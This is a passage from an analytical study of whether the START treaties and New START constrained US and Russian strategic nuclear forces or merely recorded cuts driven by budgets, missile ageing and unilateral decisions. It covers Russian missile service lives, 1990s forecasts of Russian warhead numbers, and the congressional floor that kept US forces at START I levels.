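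New START provides a harder test, because Russia's circumstances improved while the treaty was in force. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that agreements made when relations are good can forestall an arms race after they sour. This fits Albertson's account of New START, in which the ceilings had to be met just as Russia's modernisation programme was recovering, and Russia had to take warheads off its deployed launchers to comply. In September 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the ceiling. It had 540 deployed missiles and bombers, far below the 700 allowed, so any restraint at that point came from the limit on warheads.

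Russia suspended New START in February 2023, but Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) found no evidence of large-scale breaches in the three years that followed. Both governments kept signalling that they were observing its limits, and Chatham House concluded that the expectation of compliance still shaped their behaviour. An advocate of the codification view could answer that neither side wanted more deployed warheads, or that the war in Ukraine gave Russia more urgent uses for its money. The evidence for these years is also weaker because inspections and data exchanges had stopped.

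Egel and Vaynman question the common belief that states sign only what they would have done anyway, and point out that the Soviet Union developed the SS-25 missile in violation of SALT II. A government that breaks a limit presumably wanted something the limit forbade, so that part of SALT II did more than describe Soviet plans, although it failed to stop the missile.

In 2010, supporters of New START made two arguments that seem to conflict. Feinstein cited a warning from Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, that Russia would have to respond, including by enlarging its stockpile, if the United States did not ratify the treaty. Lugar reassured senators that Russia's economy ruled out a massive restructuring of its forces. He also quoted Defense Secretary Robert Gates's judgement that Russia could not achieve a militarily significant "breakout", meaning a rapid expansion beyond the limits.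 If Russia was unable to build up, the treaty's limits had little to prevent.

The two arguments are compatible if missiles and warheads are considered separately. Building new missiles takes factories and years of spending, but a country with stored warheads and spare room on its existing missiles can add those warheads much sooner. A ceiling on warheads could therefore restrain a country too poor to reach its ceiling on missiles, but only while the treaty lasted.

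### Treaties as a reason for smaller budgets

Supporters of New START argued in 2010 that treaties were one of the reasons budgets could shrink, whereas the codification view usually treats smaller budgets as a rival explanation for the reductions in forces. Lugar recalled that during the Cold War the United States could not judge Soviet capabilities accurately and spent more on weapons out of caution. He put the cost of this uncertainty at tens if not hundreds of billions of dollars.

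Military leaders made a similar case. General Chilton had warned that planners would be left guessing, and Feinstein quoted him as saying that modernising and hedging would cost more without the treaty. Gates and Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified for ratification. All three were serving the administration that had negotiated the treaty, but seven former commanders of strategic forces also supported it. Feinstein added that without inspectors, the United States would have to spend much more on watching Russia. She cited a newspaper report that it would need to focus more spy satellites on Russia, when the military could use them over Iraq and Afghanistan.

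A treaty can reduce American spending without requiring Russia to change its plans. Suppose American planners believe that Russia may have between 400 and 900 missiles in ten years, and they buy enough weapons to face 900. A verified ceiling of 700 lets them plan for 200 fewer, even if Russia was only going to build 400. Someone who later attributes the American cut to a smaller budget will be right about the immediate cause but will miss the treaty's part in it.

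This possibility complicates any comparison between the influence of treaties and that of budgets, but it does not show that treaties saved much money. Lugar's figure covers the Cold War, and he did not estimate what New START would save. Bunn cited the analyst William Kaufmann, who thought the American defence budget could fall by nearly half by 2000, but that forecast covered all military spending and assumed sweeping further agreements.

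Governments also learn about threats without treaties, as they did when the Soviet Union broke up. Lugar himself told the Senate that the first Bush administration had reduced its short-range nuclear weapons regardless of what Russia did, because the danger of a massive ground invasion of Europe had largely disappeared.

Ratifying New START did not bring lower spending on nuclear weapons either. The Obama administration had committed about $80 billion over ten years to the laboratories and plants that maintain American warheads, and it later added $5 billion. Its request for 2011 was nearly 10 percent above the previous year's budget. This money was for maintaining existing weapons, so American planners may still have bought fewer missiles than they would have without the treaty. But anyone claiming that the treaty saved money overall has to subtract this increase from any savings on missiles.

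Some of the credit given to the ceilings in the budget argument may also belong to the inspections. Albertson considers information more valuable than limits or reductions, and much of what Chilton feared losing was insight into Russian forces. An agreement to exchange data and admit inspectors, without ceilings, might have calmed American planners nearly as much. A ceiling adds a promise about future forces, which matters more when the other side can expand quickly.

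### Where the two views part on the facts

The two views disagree on four questions of fact:

1. What would Russia have kept without the treaties? The answer depends on how long Soviet missiles could stay in service, how many new ones Russia could build, and whether it would have kept more than 154 heavy missiles after 2001. If the missiles were bound to go by the treaty dates, the constraint view loses its strongest example.

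2. What would the United States have kept? It could afford a larger force, so poverty cannot explain its cuts. Plans that predate a treaty, or reductions that went below its ceilings, would support the codification view. Weapons that the Pentagon wanted to keep, and retired only because Russia had agreed to cuts as well, would support the constraint view.

3. Did New START's ceilings change what either side deployed? Each ceiling needs its own answer, since a country can have slack in missiles and none in warheads. Removing warheads shortly before the deadline, from missiles that remain in service, is difficult to explain by age or cost.

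4. What happened when no ceiling applied? If the treaties were holding forces down, numbers should have risen, or fallen more slowly, when limits lapsed or had yet to take effect. The codification view predicts little change. A short gap is a weak test, however, because new missiles take years to build and governments may hold back while they expect another treaty.

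## What economic collapse and ageing missiles did to Russia's forces, 1991 to 2009

The Soviet Union put most of its strategic weapons into service during the 1980s, so they came due for replacement at about the same time. By then Russia was short of money, and some of the factories that had made the missiles were in Ukraine. Ageing explains most of what Russia lost after 2001, but less of the earlier fall in warheads, because more than half of that fall came from silos in Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

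### How a missile force wears out

Designers certify a missile for a set number of years in service. Podvig (1998), in *The Russian Strategic Forces*, gives 15 years for the latest version of the SS-18 heavy missile and 10 years for the SS-24, a ten-warhead missile that the Soviet Union kept in silos and on trains. When those years are up, the owner can retire the missile, replace it, or show that it still works and keep it longer.

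Russia extended the lives of its missiles by test-launching some of the oldest ones. The six-warhead SS-19s of the early 1980s reached the end of their original service lives between 1992 and 1995. In 1995 and 1996, Russia launched several SS-19s that had been in silos for more than 20 years. The results allowed it to keep the type in service for 21 years, and it planned to extend this to 25. Podvig considered such extensions among Russia's most cost-effective options. Russia also had spare SS-19s that had never been fueled, including 39 bought from Ukraine. These could serve for almost 20 years once placed in silos.

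A missile's service life is harder to extend without its manufacturer. A design bureau and factory in Dnepropetrovsk, Ukraine, had developed and built the SS-18. Podvig thought Russia could extend the latest version's service life from 15 years to 20 without Ukrainian help, since this might need no new parts and a Moscow plant made much of the guidance system. But Russia could not build more of these missiles. The SS-24 also came from Ukraine, and he thought an extension highly unlikely. Russia had only ten in silos, and it considered the trains carrying the rest unsafe to run on the national railway.

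A submarine or bomber can outlast its weapons. A submarine usually lasts 25 to 30 years, but its missiles wear out sooner, so the navy has to replace them during an overhaul halfway through. Russia failed to produce replacements for the missiles on its six Typhoon submarines. Each carried 20 SS-N-20 missiles with a service life of ten years. A Ukrainian plant had made the first stage, so Russia had to move that work to its own factories while it developed a successor. Every test flight of the new missile failed. In 1997 the navy destroyed the old missiles from two Typhoons and had nothing to put in their place. In July 1998 Russia's Security Council cancelled the new missile, which left the whole class with nothing to carry once the remaining SS-N-20s expired.

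At a constant rate of production, a missile force settles at the number deployed each year multiplied by the years each missile lasts. If a country deploys ten a year and each lasts 15 years, its force settles at 150. If it then extends their lives to 20 years, no missiles retire for the next five years while ten new ones arrive each year, so the force grows to 200. If the country deploys no new missiles, extending the lives of old ones only delays the decline.

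Russia had about 750 land-based missiles at the start of 1998. If each lasted 20 years, keeping that number would have required nearly 40 new ones a year. Russia was building only one type, the single-warhead Topol-M. The Security Council's 1998 programme called for production to rise from 10 a year in 1999 to 50 by 2005, and for 350 to 400 deployed missiles by 2010, according to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces in Transition* (Podvig, 2001). The U.S. Department of State's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* lists 65 Topol-Ms in January 2009, eleven years after the first two entered service. That is just under six a year, which would sustain a force of fewer than 120 if each missile lasted 20 years.

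### What the counts show

The table gives the totals under START I's counting rules and, for the last two dates, Podvig's estimates of the actual force. The 1990 row covers the whole Soviet Union, and the other rows cover only Russia.

| Date | START I delivery vehicles | START I warheads | Podvig's delivery vehicles | Podvig's warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | 2,500 | 10,271 | – | – |
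| January 1999 | 1,422 | 6,578 | – | – |
| July 2001 | 1,198 | 5,858 | – | – |
| July 2002 | 1,119 | 5,483 | – | – |
| July 2008 | 839 | 4,138 | 667 | 3,070 |
| July 2009 | 811 | 3,906 | 608 | 2,683 |

The START totals for 1990 and 2001 come from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*, and those for 2002 from its *Current Strategic Nuclear Forces of the Former Soviet Union* (2002). The 1999 row comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *START I Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1999), the 2008 START total from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), and the July 2009 total from Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2009).

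The two sets of figures differ mainly because START I's totals include empty launchers. In January 2009 the official count still included 40 Typhoon launch tubes and attributed 400 warheads to them, although the missiles had reached the end of their service lives a decade earlier. Missiles still in service probably carried about as many warheads as were counted under START I. Kristensen, in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* (2011), said the first New START figures supported a long-held suspicion that Russia normally loaded its missiles fully.

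Between September 1990 and July 2001 the START count fell by 1,302 delivery vehicles and 4,413 warheads. About 70 percent of the fall in vehicles (922) came from the oldest types, which were three types of early land-based missile (the SS-11, SS-13 and SS-17), three types of early submarine missile and the older Bear bombers. But most of these carried one warhead each, or counted as one, so they accounted for only 1,063 warheads, less than a quarter of the fall in warheads.

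More than half of the warheads removed from the count had been assigned to silos outside Russia. Kazakhstan had 104 SS-18s, and Ukraine had 130 silos for SS-19s and 46 for SS-24s. Together these counted as 2,280 warheads under START I's rules. Age does not explain their loss, at least in Kazakhstan, where the missiles were the newest SS-18s, first deployed in 1988. Russia took those missiles back, and Podvig thought it had used some to replace older ones.

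The Soviet Union's break-up left these silos outside Russia, and an agreement then helped to close them. In May 1992 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine became parties to START I through the Lisbon Protocol, and agreed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. The closures are hard to credit to START I's ceilings, but they also did not result from the decline in Russian means on which the codification view usually rests.

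Russia had given up little of the multiple-warhead force on its own territory. In July 2001, five months before START I's final deadline, it still had 322 of its original 384 silos for the SS-18, SS-19 and SS-24.

Wear had a much clearer effect after that. Between July 2002 and January 2009, Russia removed 275 land-based missiles from the START count (165 single-warhead SS-25s, 44 SS-18s, 36 rail-based SS-24s and 30 SS-19s). It added 35 Topol-Ms, so the force shrank from 709 missiles to 469. START I required no further cuts in these years, and the 2002 Moscow Treaty did not limit delivery vehicles, so no treaty limit then in force can explain the retirements.

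### What Russia retired on time and what went early

START data do not give each missile's age, but the years in which each type entered service are a rough guide. The first SS-25s date from 1985, and Podvig expected Russia to keep them for at least 15 years, so their retirement was due from 2000. The rail-based SS-24s date from 1987 and had passed their original ten-year service life by 2002. The older version of the SS-18 entered service between 1979 and 1983 and would have had to be retired between 2000 and 2005 even with a 20-year life. Most of what Russia retired after 2002 was therefore at or near the end of its planned life.

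The SS-25 also shows how much extending missiles' service lives could slow the decline. In 1998 Podvig calculated that if Russia retired each SS-25 after 15 years, the 360 then deployed would fall to 288 by the end of 2001 and 45 by January 2008. Russia still had 345 in July 2002 and 180 in January 2009, more than 130 of which would already have been retired under the 15-year rule.

Russia retired some weapons early. By April 1997 it had removed SS-19s from ten silos at its Tatishchevo base to make room for Topol-Ms, though it was then planning to keep the SS-19 for up to 25 years. The hulls of its six Typhoon submarines, built between 1980 and 1989, could have served until some time between 2005 and 2019. But Podvig (1999), in *Russian Nuclear Forces in Ten Years with and without START II*, reported that three had already left service and expected the rest to follow within a year or two.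 No treaty required the submarines' early retirement, which happened because their missiles had worn out and the replacement had failed.

The silos in Kazakhstan are the clearest case of early destruction under an agreement. The case of Ukraine's SS-24s is less clear. Ukraine destroyed its last SS-24 silo on 30 October 2001, about five weeks before START I's deadline, but this type of missile had first entered service in the late 1980s and was certified for only ten years of service. The agreement probably brought the missiles' retirement forward by a few years at most.

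### Whether Russia cut faster than the treaties required

As New START expired, Alexander Yermakov (2026), a researcher at the Primakov Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, wrote that the United States and Russia had cut "even more aggressively than required under START I and II". This is true of Russia's delivery vehicles under START I. By January 1999 Russia had 1,422, already below the ceiling of 1,600 that would apply almost three years later. In July 2001 it had 1,198.

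Russia was also well ahead of the treaty's schedule on warheads at first. The treaty text reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) set an interim ceiling of 9,150 warheads for December 1997. Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1998) lists 6,680 for Russia a month later. Even with the 932 that still counted against Ukraine, the total was 7,612, more than 1,500 below the ceiling.

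The final warhead ceilings were much tighter. In July 2001 Russia had 5,858 warheads and Ukraine 130, together 12 below the limit of 6,000. Russia's missiles were counted as carrying 5,232 warheads, above the missile limit of 4,900, and a year later the count was 4,859. NTI reports that both sides met the December 2001 deadline, so Russia must have removed more than 300 missile warheads from the count within about five months.

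The pace of cuts also suggests that the deadline mattered. Russia's missile warheads fell by about 120 a year from January 1998 to January 2000, the date of the figures in Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*. They fell by about 410 a year over the next two and a half years, which included the deadline, and by about 240 a year from July 2002 to January 2009. Some of the faster decline around 2001 may have come from older missiles reaching their age limits together. But Russia finished just 41 warheads below the ceiling, which suggests that it was aiming for the limit, as the 1996 total of American delivery vehicles suggests the United States was.

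Podvig had predicted this in 1998. He calculated that the limit of 4,900 would in effect hold Russia to fewer than 1,800 warheads on submarines, because otherwise it would have to destroy silos it needed for the Topol-M. In July 2002 its submarines were counted as carrying 1,744 warheads.

Russia could meet this limit without giving up working missiles, however. Its count in July 2001 still included five Typhoon submarines with 1,000 warheads. Three of the six Typhoons had left service by 1999, so at least two of the five still counted were out of use. Destroying the launch tubes on those two would have taken 400 warheads off the count, more than the 332 required. The limit forced Russia to destroy launchers by a certain date but did little to reduce the force it could use.

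The limit of 154 heavy missiles, however, probably brought forward the retirement of a couple of dozen SS-18s by a few years. Russia had 180 SS-18s in January 2000, 166 in July 2001 and 148 in July 2002. In 1998 Podvig expected it to have about 128 that were new enough to keep after the deadline. The older ones would have reached 20 years by 2005 at the latest. By January 2009 Russia had 104.

Yermakov's judgement fits START II less well. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2008) put Russia's force in January 2008, just after the treaty's postponed deadline, at 682 launchers and 3,100 warheads, within the treaty's range of 3,000–3,500 warheads rather than below it. A year later Russia still had 224 multiple-warhead SS-18s and SS-19s, with 1,760 warheads under START I's counting rules. START II, which never took effect, would have banned these missiles, and removing them was its main purpose.

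### What forecasters expected in the 1990s

Before the outcome was known, several analysts estimated what Russia could keep with and without START II. Their forecasts are the nearest thing to a written baseline. Dean Wilkening's *The Evolution of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Force* (1998) warned that most of the existing force would be obsolete soon after 2000 and that financial uncertainty made accurate estimates impossible. It still projected that Russia could maintain slightly more than 4,000 warheads for two decades under START I, about half the American number. The last column of the table uses Podvig's count.

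| Forecast | Date it applied to | Warheads with START II | Warheads without START II | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podvig, 1998 | January 2008 | 2,076 | 4,031 | 3,100 (January 2008) |
| Wilkening, 1998 | The next two decades | 1,800–2,500 | Slightly over 4,000 | 3,100 (January 2008) |
| Podvig, 1999 | 2008 | About 1,300 | About 3,000 | 3,100 (January 2008) |
| Podvig, 2001 | 2010 | At most 1,100 | – | 2,683 (July 2009) |

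START II never took effect, so it is fair to judge the first three by their forecasts for that case. Both 1998 forecasts were about 900 warheads too high. Podvig's forecast for delivery vehicles was close. His table gives a total of 700 for January 2008, though its rows add up to 646, and the actual number was 682.

Podvig's warhead forecast was too high because of the kinds of missile Russia kept. He expected 413 land-based missiles with 2,215 warheads. By his count in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2008), Russia had 415 in July 2008, but they could carry only 1,575 warheads. It had fewer ten-warhead SS-18s than he expected and far more single-warhead SS-25s. He also assumed that three Typhoon submarines would still carry 600 warheads, but a few months later Russia cancelled the missile they needed. Submarines carried 611 warheads in 2008, instead of the 1,016 he had expected.

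His forecast of 3,000 warheads in 1999 was almost exactly right, though some of the assumptions behind it proved wrong. He started from 1,300 warheads under START II, including 300 on Topol-Ms. Without the treaty, Russia could also keep 90 SS-18s with 900 warheads and deploy about 30 SS-19s with 180. If it put three warheads on each Topol-M, it would gain another 600, for a total of 2,980. By 2009 Russia had only 65 Topol-Ms, each with one warhead under START's count, and it made up the difference by keeping more of its old missiles.

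Among those who studied these forces closely, Podvig gave perhaps the clearest statement, in 2001, of the view that treaties recorded cuts that decay and budgets had already forced. He expected Russia to fall to about 1,000 strategic warheads within a decade and thought that no new agreement could do much to change this, because Russia was "planning to implement these reductions in any event". By his own count, Russia had 2,683 in July 2009, well over twice his upper estimate for 2010.

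That estimate assumed Russia would follow its 1998 programme, which complied with START II and would have retired the multiple-warhead missiles. He acknowledged that American missile defences might lead Russia to change course. After the United States left the missile defence treaty and START II collapsed, Russia kept many of its SS-18s and SS-19s. In January 2009 these two types counted for 1,760 warheads under START I, more than the gap between his estimate and the outcome.

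The forecasts support the view that START I recorded cuts that decay and budgets were already forcing. Analysts in 1998 expected Russia to fall to about 4,000 warheads, well below the START I limit of 6,000. But the forecasts imply that START II would have caused cuts itself. Podvig's two scenarios for 2008 differ by 1,955 warheads, all of them on land-based missiles that Russia could have kept in service. If START II had taken effect and Russia had complied, it would have had to destroy many of those missiles before they wore out.

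### How far the decline was a decision

A government can't stop its missiles ageing, but it decides which ones to repair and how many to build. The Moscow-area Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies had "little doubt" that Russia would have found money for modernisation if it had judged its situation dangerous. The centre believed the government expected conditions to stay stable enough to modernise slowly.

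The number of new missiles gives this some support. Russia added 18 Topol-Ms in 1998 and 1999, around the time of its worst financial crisis, but only 45 in the nine years from January 2000, so the average fell from nine a year to five. If a shortage of money alone had set the rate, it should have risen as the economy recovered, and Podvig saw signs of recovery by 2001. Deployment is an imperfect guide to spending, since Russia was also developing a new submarine missile and had resumed production of an older one. But it could probably have afforded more Topol-Ms than it bought.

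In 2000, Russian leaders argued openly over a General Staff proposal to move money from nuclear to conventional forces and make deep cuts in deployed missiles and warheads. NTI describes the dispute as one between generals who had fought in Chechnya and a "missile mafia" of officers and industrialists tied to nuclear weapons. In August the Security Council ordered the armed forces as a whole to shed 375,000 people by 2005 but declined to take radical measures against the missile forces, choosing a slower decline for them than the General Staff had proposed.

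Russia also had stronger reasons to spend its small budget on nuclear weapons than on most other forces. A working paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States argued that Russia saw them as a cheaper substitute for a modern army it could not afford. Another paper for the commission, Gouré's *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Forces*, argued that Moscow had a plan for a smaller strategic force and was trying seriously to carry it out, despite disputes over money and reform. On this evidence, Russia's leaders cut strategic forces reluctantly, and after much else had already been lost.

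Russia later extended some of these age limits. NTI's *Russia Missile Overview* records that it has extended the service life of the latest SS-18 version several times beyond the planned 15 years, and that the commander of its missile forces thought 33 years possible. Podvig had assumed 20. Forecasts that treat a certified life as a fixed end date therefore overstate how certain a force is to shrink. Age still constrained some weapons, however. Without the Ukrainian factory, Russia could keep old SS-18s in service but could not replace any that failed.

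A decision not to keep missiles in service counts in favour of the treaties only if they changed what Moscow chose to fund, and there is some evidence that they did. Podvig reports that the 1998 programme was partly a response to the protocol that gave Russia five more years to carry out START II. Russian leaders also thought they had secured American adherence to the missile defence treaty, so they could plan for a smaller force. The programme apparently included no new land-based multiple-warhead missile and no life extensions for existing ones except the newest SS-18s.

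START I may have limited the Topol-M as well. According to the Congressional Research Service, a party could not deploy an existing type of missile with more warheads than the treaty's database listed for it. Russia had declared the Topol-M a modification of the SS-25, which was counted as carrying one warhead. This seems to have prevented Russia from putting three warheads on the Topol-M before START I expired. Russia had 65 of the missiles in 2009, so two more warheads on each would have added 130, far fewer than the thousands it lost in other ways.

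The United States paid for some of the destruction of weapons in the former Soviet states through a programme that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had started in 1991. Where a launcher was already out of use, destroying it lowered the START count without shrinking the usable force, though it also made it harder for Russia to bring the launcher back. Without this help, Russia might have found it harder to meet the ceiling on missile warheads in December 2001, when it was only just below the limit. American money and START I's deadline therefore contributed to the fall in the official count, even where the missiles had already worn out.

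## What budgets and unilateral decisions did to American forces, 1990 to 2010

American presidents made most of the big U.S. cuts before any treaty required them, as the Soviet threat faded and new weapons proved expensive. START I did require the United States to remove several hundred warheads from its missiles. But in the late 1990s the treaties slowed reductions, because Congress treated START I's limits as a minimum and barred the Pentagon from retiring submarines and missiles it no longer wanted.

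The table lists the main cuts with the nearest treaty. The Peacekeeper, also called the MX, was a land-based missile with ten warheads. The Minuteman II carried one warhead and the Minuteman III up to three. The small missile, nicknamed Midgetman, was a single-warhead design that the Air Force was still developing. The B-2 was a new stealth bomber.

| Date | Cut | Nearest treaty | Main reasons given |
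|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1991 | Planned B-2s down from 132 to 75; planned Trident submarines down from at least 23 to 18 | START I, still under negotiation | Money and a weaker Soviet threat |
| September 1991 | End of the rail-based Peacekeeper and of mobile basing for the small missile; 450 Minuteman IIs and all bombers off alert | START I, signed two months earlier | Weaker Soviet threat; for the Minuteman IIs, also START I |
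| January 1992 | B-2 production limited to 20; end of the small missile | START II, signed a year later | End of the Soviet Union, and money |
| November 2001 | Deployed warheads to fall to 1,700–2,200 within a decade | SORT, signed six months later | Better relations with Russia |
| 2002–2005 | Retirement of all 50 Peacekeepers | START II, never in force; SORT, with no limit on missiles | At first START II, later better relations with Russia |
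| From 2002 | Trident submarines with nuclear missiles down from 18 to 14 | START II and SORT, as above | At first START II and money, later better relations with Russia |
| 2007–2008 | Minuteman IIIs down from 500 to 450 | SORT, with no limit on missiles | A Pentagon review in 2006 |

### What START I still required

In September 1991, eight weeks after the signing of START I, Reischauer (1991), the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), told the Senate how much money the treaty would save. His estimate depended on which American plan he used as the baseline.

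Under the Pentagon's plan of January 1990, the United States would have bought 132 B-2s and at least 23 Trident submarines, moved its 50 Peacekeepers from silos onto trains, and kept more of its old Minuteman IIs. Compared with that plan, complying with START I would save nearly $7 billion a year over 15 years. But by 1991 the administration had cut the plan to 75 B-2s and 18 submarines and left the Peacekeepers in their silos. Compared with the newer plan, the treaty would save at most a few hundred million dollars a year, out of about $50 billion. Monitoring and compliance costs might offset those savings for the first several years.

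The treaty therefore deserves credit for either $7 billion a year or almost nothing, depending on why the administration changed its plan. Reischauer said that progress in the START talks might have allowed the administration to propose the cuts early, but that some could have come from budget pressure. He expected the two causes to mix again. If a deeper treaty began to look realistic, budget pressure might bring about its cuts before anyone had completed it. The order of events can't show which cause mattered more, because weapons that a coming treaty may restrict are easier to cut when people are looking for savings.

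His figures show what START I would have added to the 1991 plan. They are estimates of the warheads actually carried, which far outnumbered those START I counted.

| | Early 1991 | Under the 1991 plan, without START I | Under the 1991 plan, with START I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 1,885 | 1,749 | 1,600 |
| Strategic warheads | 12,850 | 11,534 | 10,455 |

By this estimate, START I would have caused slightly over half of the fall in delivery vehicles (149 of 285) and slightly under half of the fall in warheads (1,079 of 2,395). CBO assumed that all of the treaty's cuts would come from the Minuteman III force. The Air Force would retire 149 of these missiles and remove two warheads from each of another 316. The baseline was partly CBO's own projection, because the Pentagon's formal plans covered only six years. It also included 500 small missiles that the administration had not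 committed to deploying.

Two days after this testimony, on 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced nuclear cuts on television without negotiating them first. He said a surprise Soviet invasion of Western Europe was no longer a realistic threat. He withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, took the strategic bombers off alert, and ended work on the rail-based Peacekeeper and on mobile basing for the small missile. START I didn't require him to give up mobile missiles. American negotiators had first proposed banning them, then settled for a limit of 1,100 warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service.

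Bush also took 450 Minuteman IIs off alert at once and promised to speed up their destruction after ratification. He described them as already due for retirement under START I. The treaty made it easier for him to choose which missiles to stand down, but the Air Force would probably have retired these within some years anyway, since CBO's estimate of the American force without START I also included no Minuteman IIs.

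Bush went further in January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved. In his State of the Union address, he limited the B-2 to 20 aircraft and cancelled the small ICBM altogether. He gave the end of the Cold War as his reason and promised that his wider defence cuts would save $50 billion over five years.

These decisions brought planned American forces under START I's ceiling of 1,600 delivery vehicles almost three years before the treaty took effect. Without the 500 small missiles and 55 of the B-2s, the 1991 plan comes to 1,194 delivery vehicles, about 400 below the ceiling.

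Even after all of Bush's cancellations, however, the United States was planning to keep more warheads on missiles than the 4,900 START I allowed. Fifty Peacekeepers with ten warheads each, 500 Minuteman IIIs with three each, and 18 submarines carrying 24 missiles with eight warheads each come to 5,456, which is 556 over the limit. The United States met the limit partly by removing warheads from Minuteman III and Trident missiles that stayed in service. This saves very little money, so the budget is a poor explanation for this part of the reduction.

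The official American count of 1,607 delivery vehicles in 1996, just above the treaty's ceiling of 1,600, is also doubtful evidence that the Pentagon was sizing its forces to fit the treaty, because the force in use was much smaller. Two years later, by CBO's figures, the United States had about 200 bombers, 550 land-based missiles and 18 Trident submarines, or roughly 1,180 delivery vehicles. Most of the difference was probably empty silos, old submarine tubes and stored bombers, which still counted under the treaty. The ceiling thus made the United States destroy old launchers by a certain date, much as it did in Russia, but did little to reduce the force in use.

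### Where the money was

The largest savings came from weapons the United States never bought. The cancellations between January 1990 and September 1991 account for most of Reischauer's $7 billion a year. Retiring weapons that already existed saved much less. In *Estimated Budgetary Impacts of Alternative Levels of Strategic Forces*, a CBO analysis requested by the Senate's Democratic leader, O'Neill (1998) estimated that maintaining the existing force would cost $22 billion a year in the long run, and that cutting it to START II's 3,500 warheads would save about $800 million a year, less than 4 percent.

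Further cuts in warheads might save little or nothing, because most of the expense lies in the submarines, missiles and bombers, the crews that operate them and the factories that replace them. The Clinton and Yeltsin governments had agreed in 1997 to negotiate a third START treaty with a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads. If the United States met a limit of 2,500 by taking warheads off its missiles, O'Neill expected little or no extra saving. If it retired 200 Minutemen and 10 bombers and took one warhead off each Trident missile, it would save about $1.5 billion a year compared with the 1998 force.

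The kind of cut is a rough guide to its cause. A government short of money will cancel purchases and retire whole weapons. It has little financial reason to remove warheads from missiles it keeps, known as downloading, but doing so can bring it under a treaty's warhead limit. This suggests that budgets and a weaker threat caused the cancellations of 1990 to 1992, and that START I caused the downloading of the 1990s. This evidence is imperfect because a weaker threat can justify either kind of cut.

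The target list is better evidence for the effect of the threat. American planners worked out how many warheads they needed from the targets they were told to cover. In 1991, according to Reischauer, war plans apparently called for striking about 8,000 targets in the Soviet Union. In June 2000, Senator Bob Kerrey, citing published accounts, told the Senate that the list had 2,260 targets in Russia, of which 1,100 were nuclear sites, 500 were conventional forces, 500 were industries that supported war and 160 were leadership sites (Congressional Record, 2000). The two lists may not be strictly comparable, because Kerrey's was for the smallest force the Pentagon considered adequate. But the difference is so large that a shorter list must explain much of the fall in the number of warheads officers said they needed.

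Kerrey stressed that this number began with a presidential directive. The president says what American forces must be able to destroy, and Strategic Command, which operates those forces, draws up the targets and requests the weapons. A president can therefore lower the requirement by changing the directive, without consulting Russia. Treaties could still influence the process, since officers reviewed the minimum force in 1997 before the summit where Clinton and Yeltsin set their target for a third treaty.

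### How Congress turned a ceiling into a floor

By 1998 the Pentagon planned to reach START II's limits by the end of 2007. The Navy would retire its four oldest Trident submarines by 2003, and the Air Force would retire its 50 Peacekeeper missiles by 2008. The Senate had approved START II in January 1996, but the Russian parliament, the Duma, had not.

Congress then made the cuts depend on the Duma. Section 1302 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105–85* (1997), the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, barred the Pentagon from spending money to retire or dismantle strategic weapons below four levels:

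- 71 B-52H bombers
- 18 Trident submarines
- 500 Minuteman IIIs
- 50 Peacekeepers

Kerrey calculated that a force of this size carried just over 6,000 warheads, about as many as START I allowed. The defence secretary could waive the limits only if START II took effect during the fiscal year, and only as far as the treaty required. Even then, the Pentagon could not retire large numbers of these weapons early until 30 days after the president had reported to Congress on whether the United States would be disarming much faster than Russia. Congress also ordered a plan for keeping a START I force beyond October 1999, in case no later treaty took effect before 2004.

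Suppose a country has 700 missiles, a treaty's ceiling is 700, and its generals think 500 would be enough. The country and its rival have signed a second treaty with a ceiling of 500, but the rival's parliament has not ratified it. Legislators may then forbid any cut below 700 until it does, to keep the extra 200 missiles as an inducement or to avoid having fewer missiles than the rival is allowed. The country ends up with 200 more missiles than its generals want, because the first treaty set the level and legislators won't go below it until the rival ratifies the second. The measure of depth does not capture this effect.

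In May 1999 Kerrey tried to repeal the floor and lost by 56 votes to 44. Senators gave both kinds of reason for keeping it. Bob Smith, a New Hampshire Republican, wanted to keep up pressure on the Duma, according to the Arms Control Association's *Kerrey Amendment on Nuclear Reductions Defeated*. He also thought that cutting without Russia would come close to abandoning "the formal arms control process", as quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Senate Rejects Measure to Allow Unilateral US Nuclear Reductions* (1999). John Warner, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, argued that relations with Russia and China were too uncertain for unilateral cuts.

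The Clinton administration wanted the floor repealed, complaining that the law prevented the president from building the "most capable, cost effective force possible". Carl Levin, the committee's senior Democrat, told the Senate in June 2000 that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to reduce forces to START II levels and had testified that staying at START I levels wasted money. Levin supported repeal, but his account, printed in the next day's Congressional Record (2000), fits the Pentagon's own plans.

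Kerrey's main argument was that by keeping too many weapons, the United States encouraged Russia to keep more than it could control, which made an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Russia's warhead count still fell while the American floor was in force. The floor may have slowed that decline, but nobody in the debate offered evidence that it did. In making his case in 1999, Kerrey said that START I required Russia to have 6,000 warheads, but the treaty only forbade it to have more.

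The Duma approved START II in April 2000, with conditions. Kerrey hoped his opponents would now declare victory and drop the floor. Warner replied that the Duma had tied its approval to agreements on missile defence that Clinton had not sent to the Senate. He proposed letting a president waive the floor, but only after a new review of nuclear forces. That review would accompany a general defence review expected in December 2001, and Clinton would leave office in January of that year. Warner said Clinton remained free to negotiate, but that no sound review could be finished in the time he had left.

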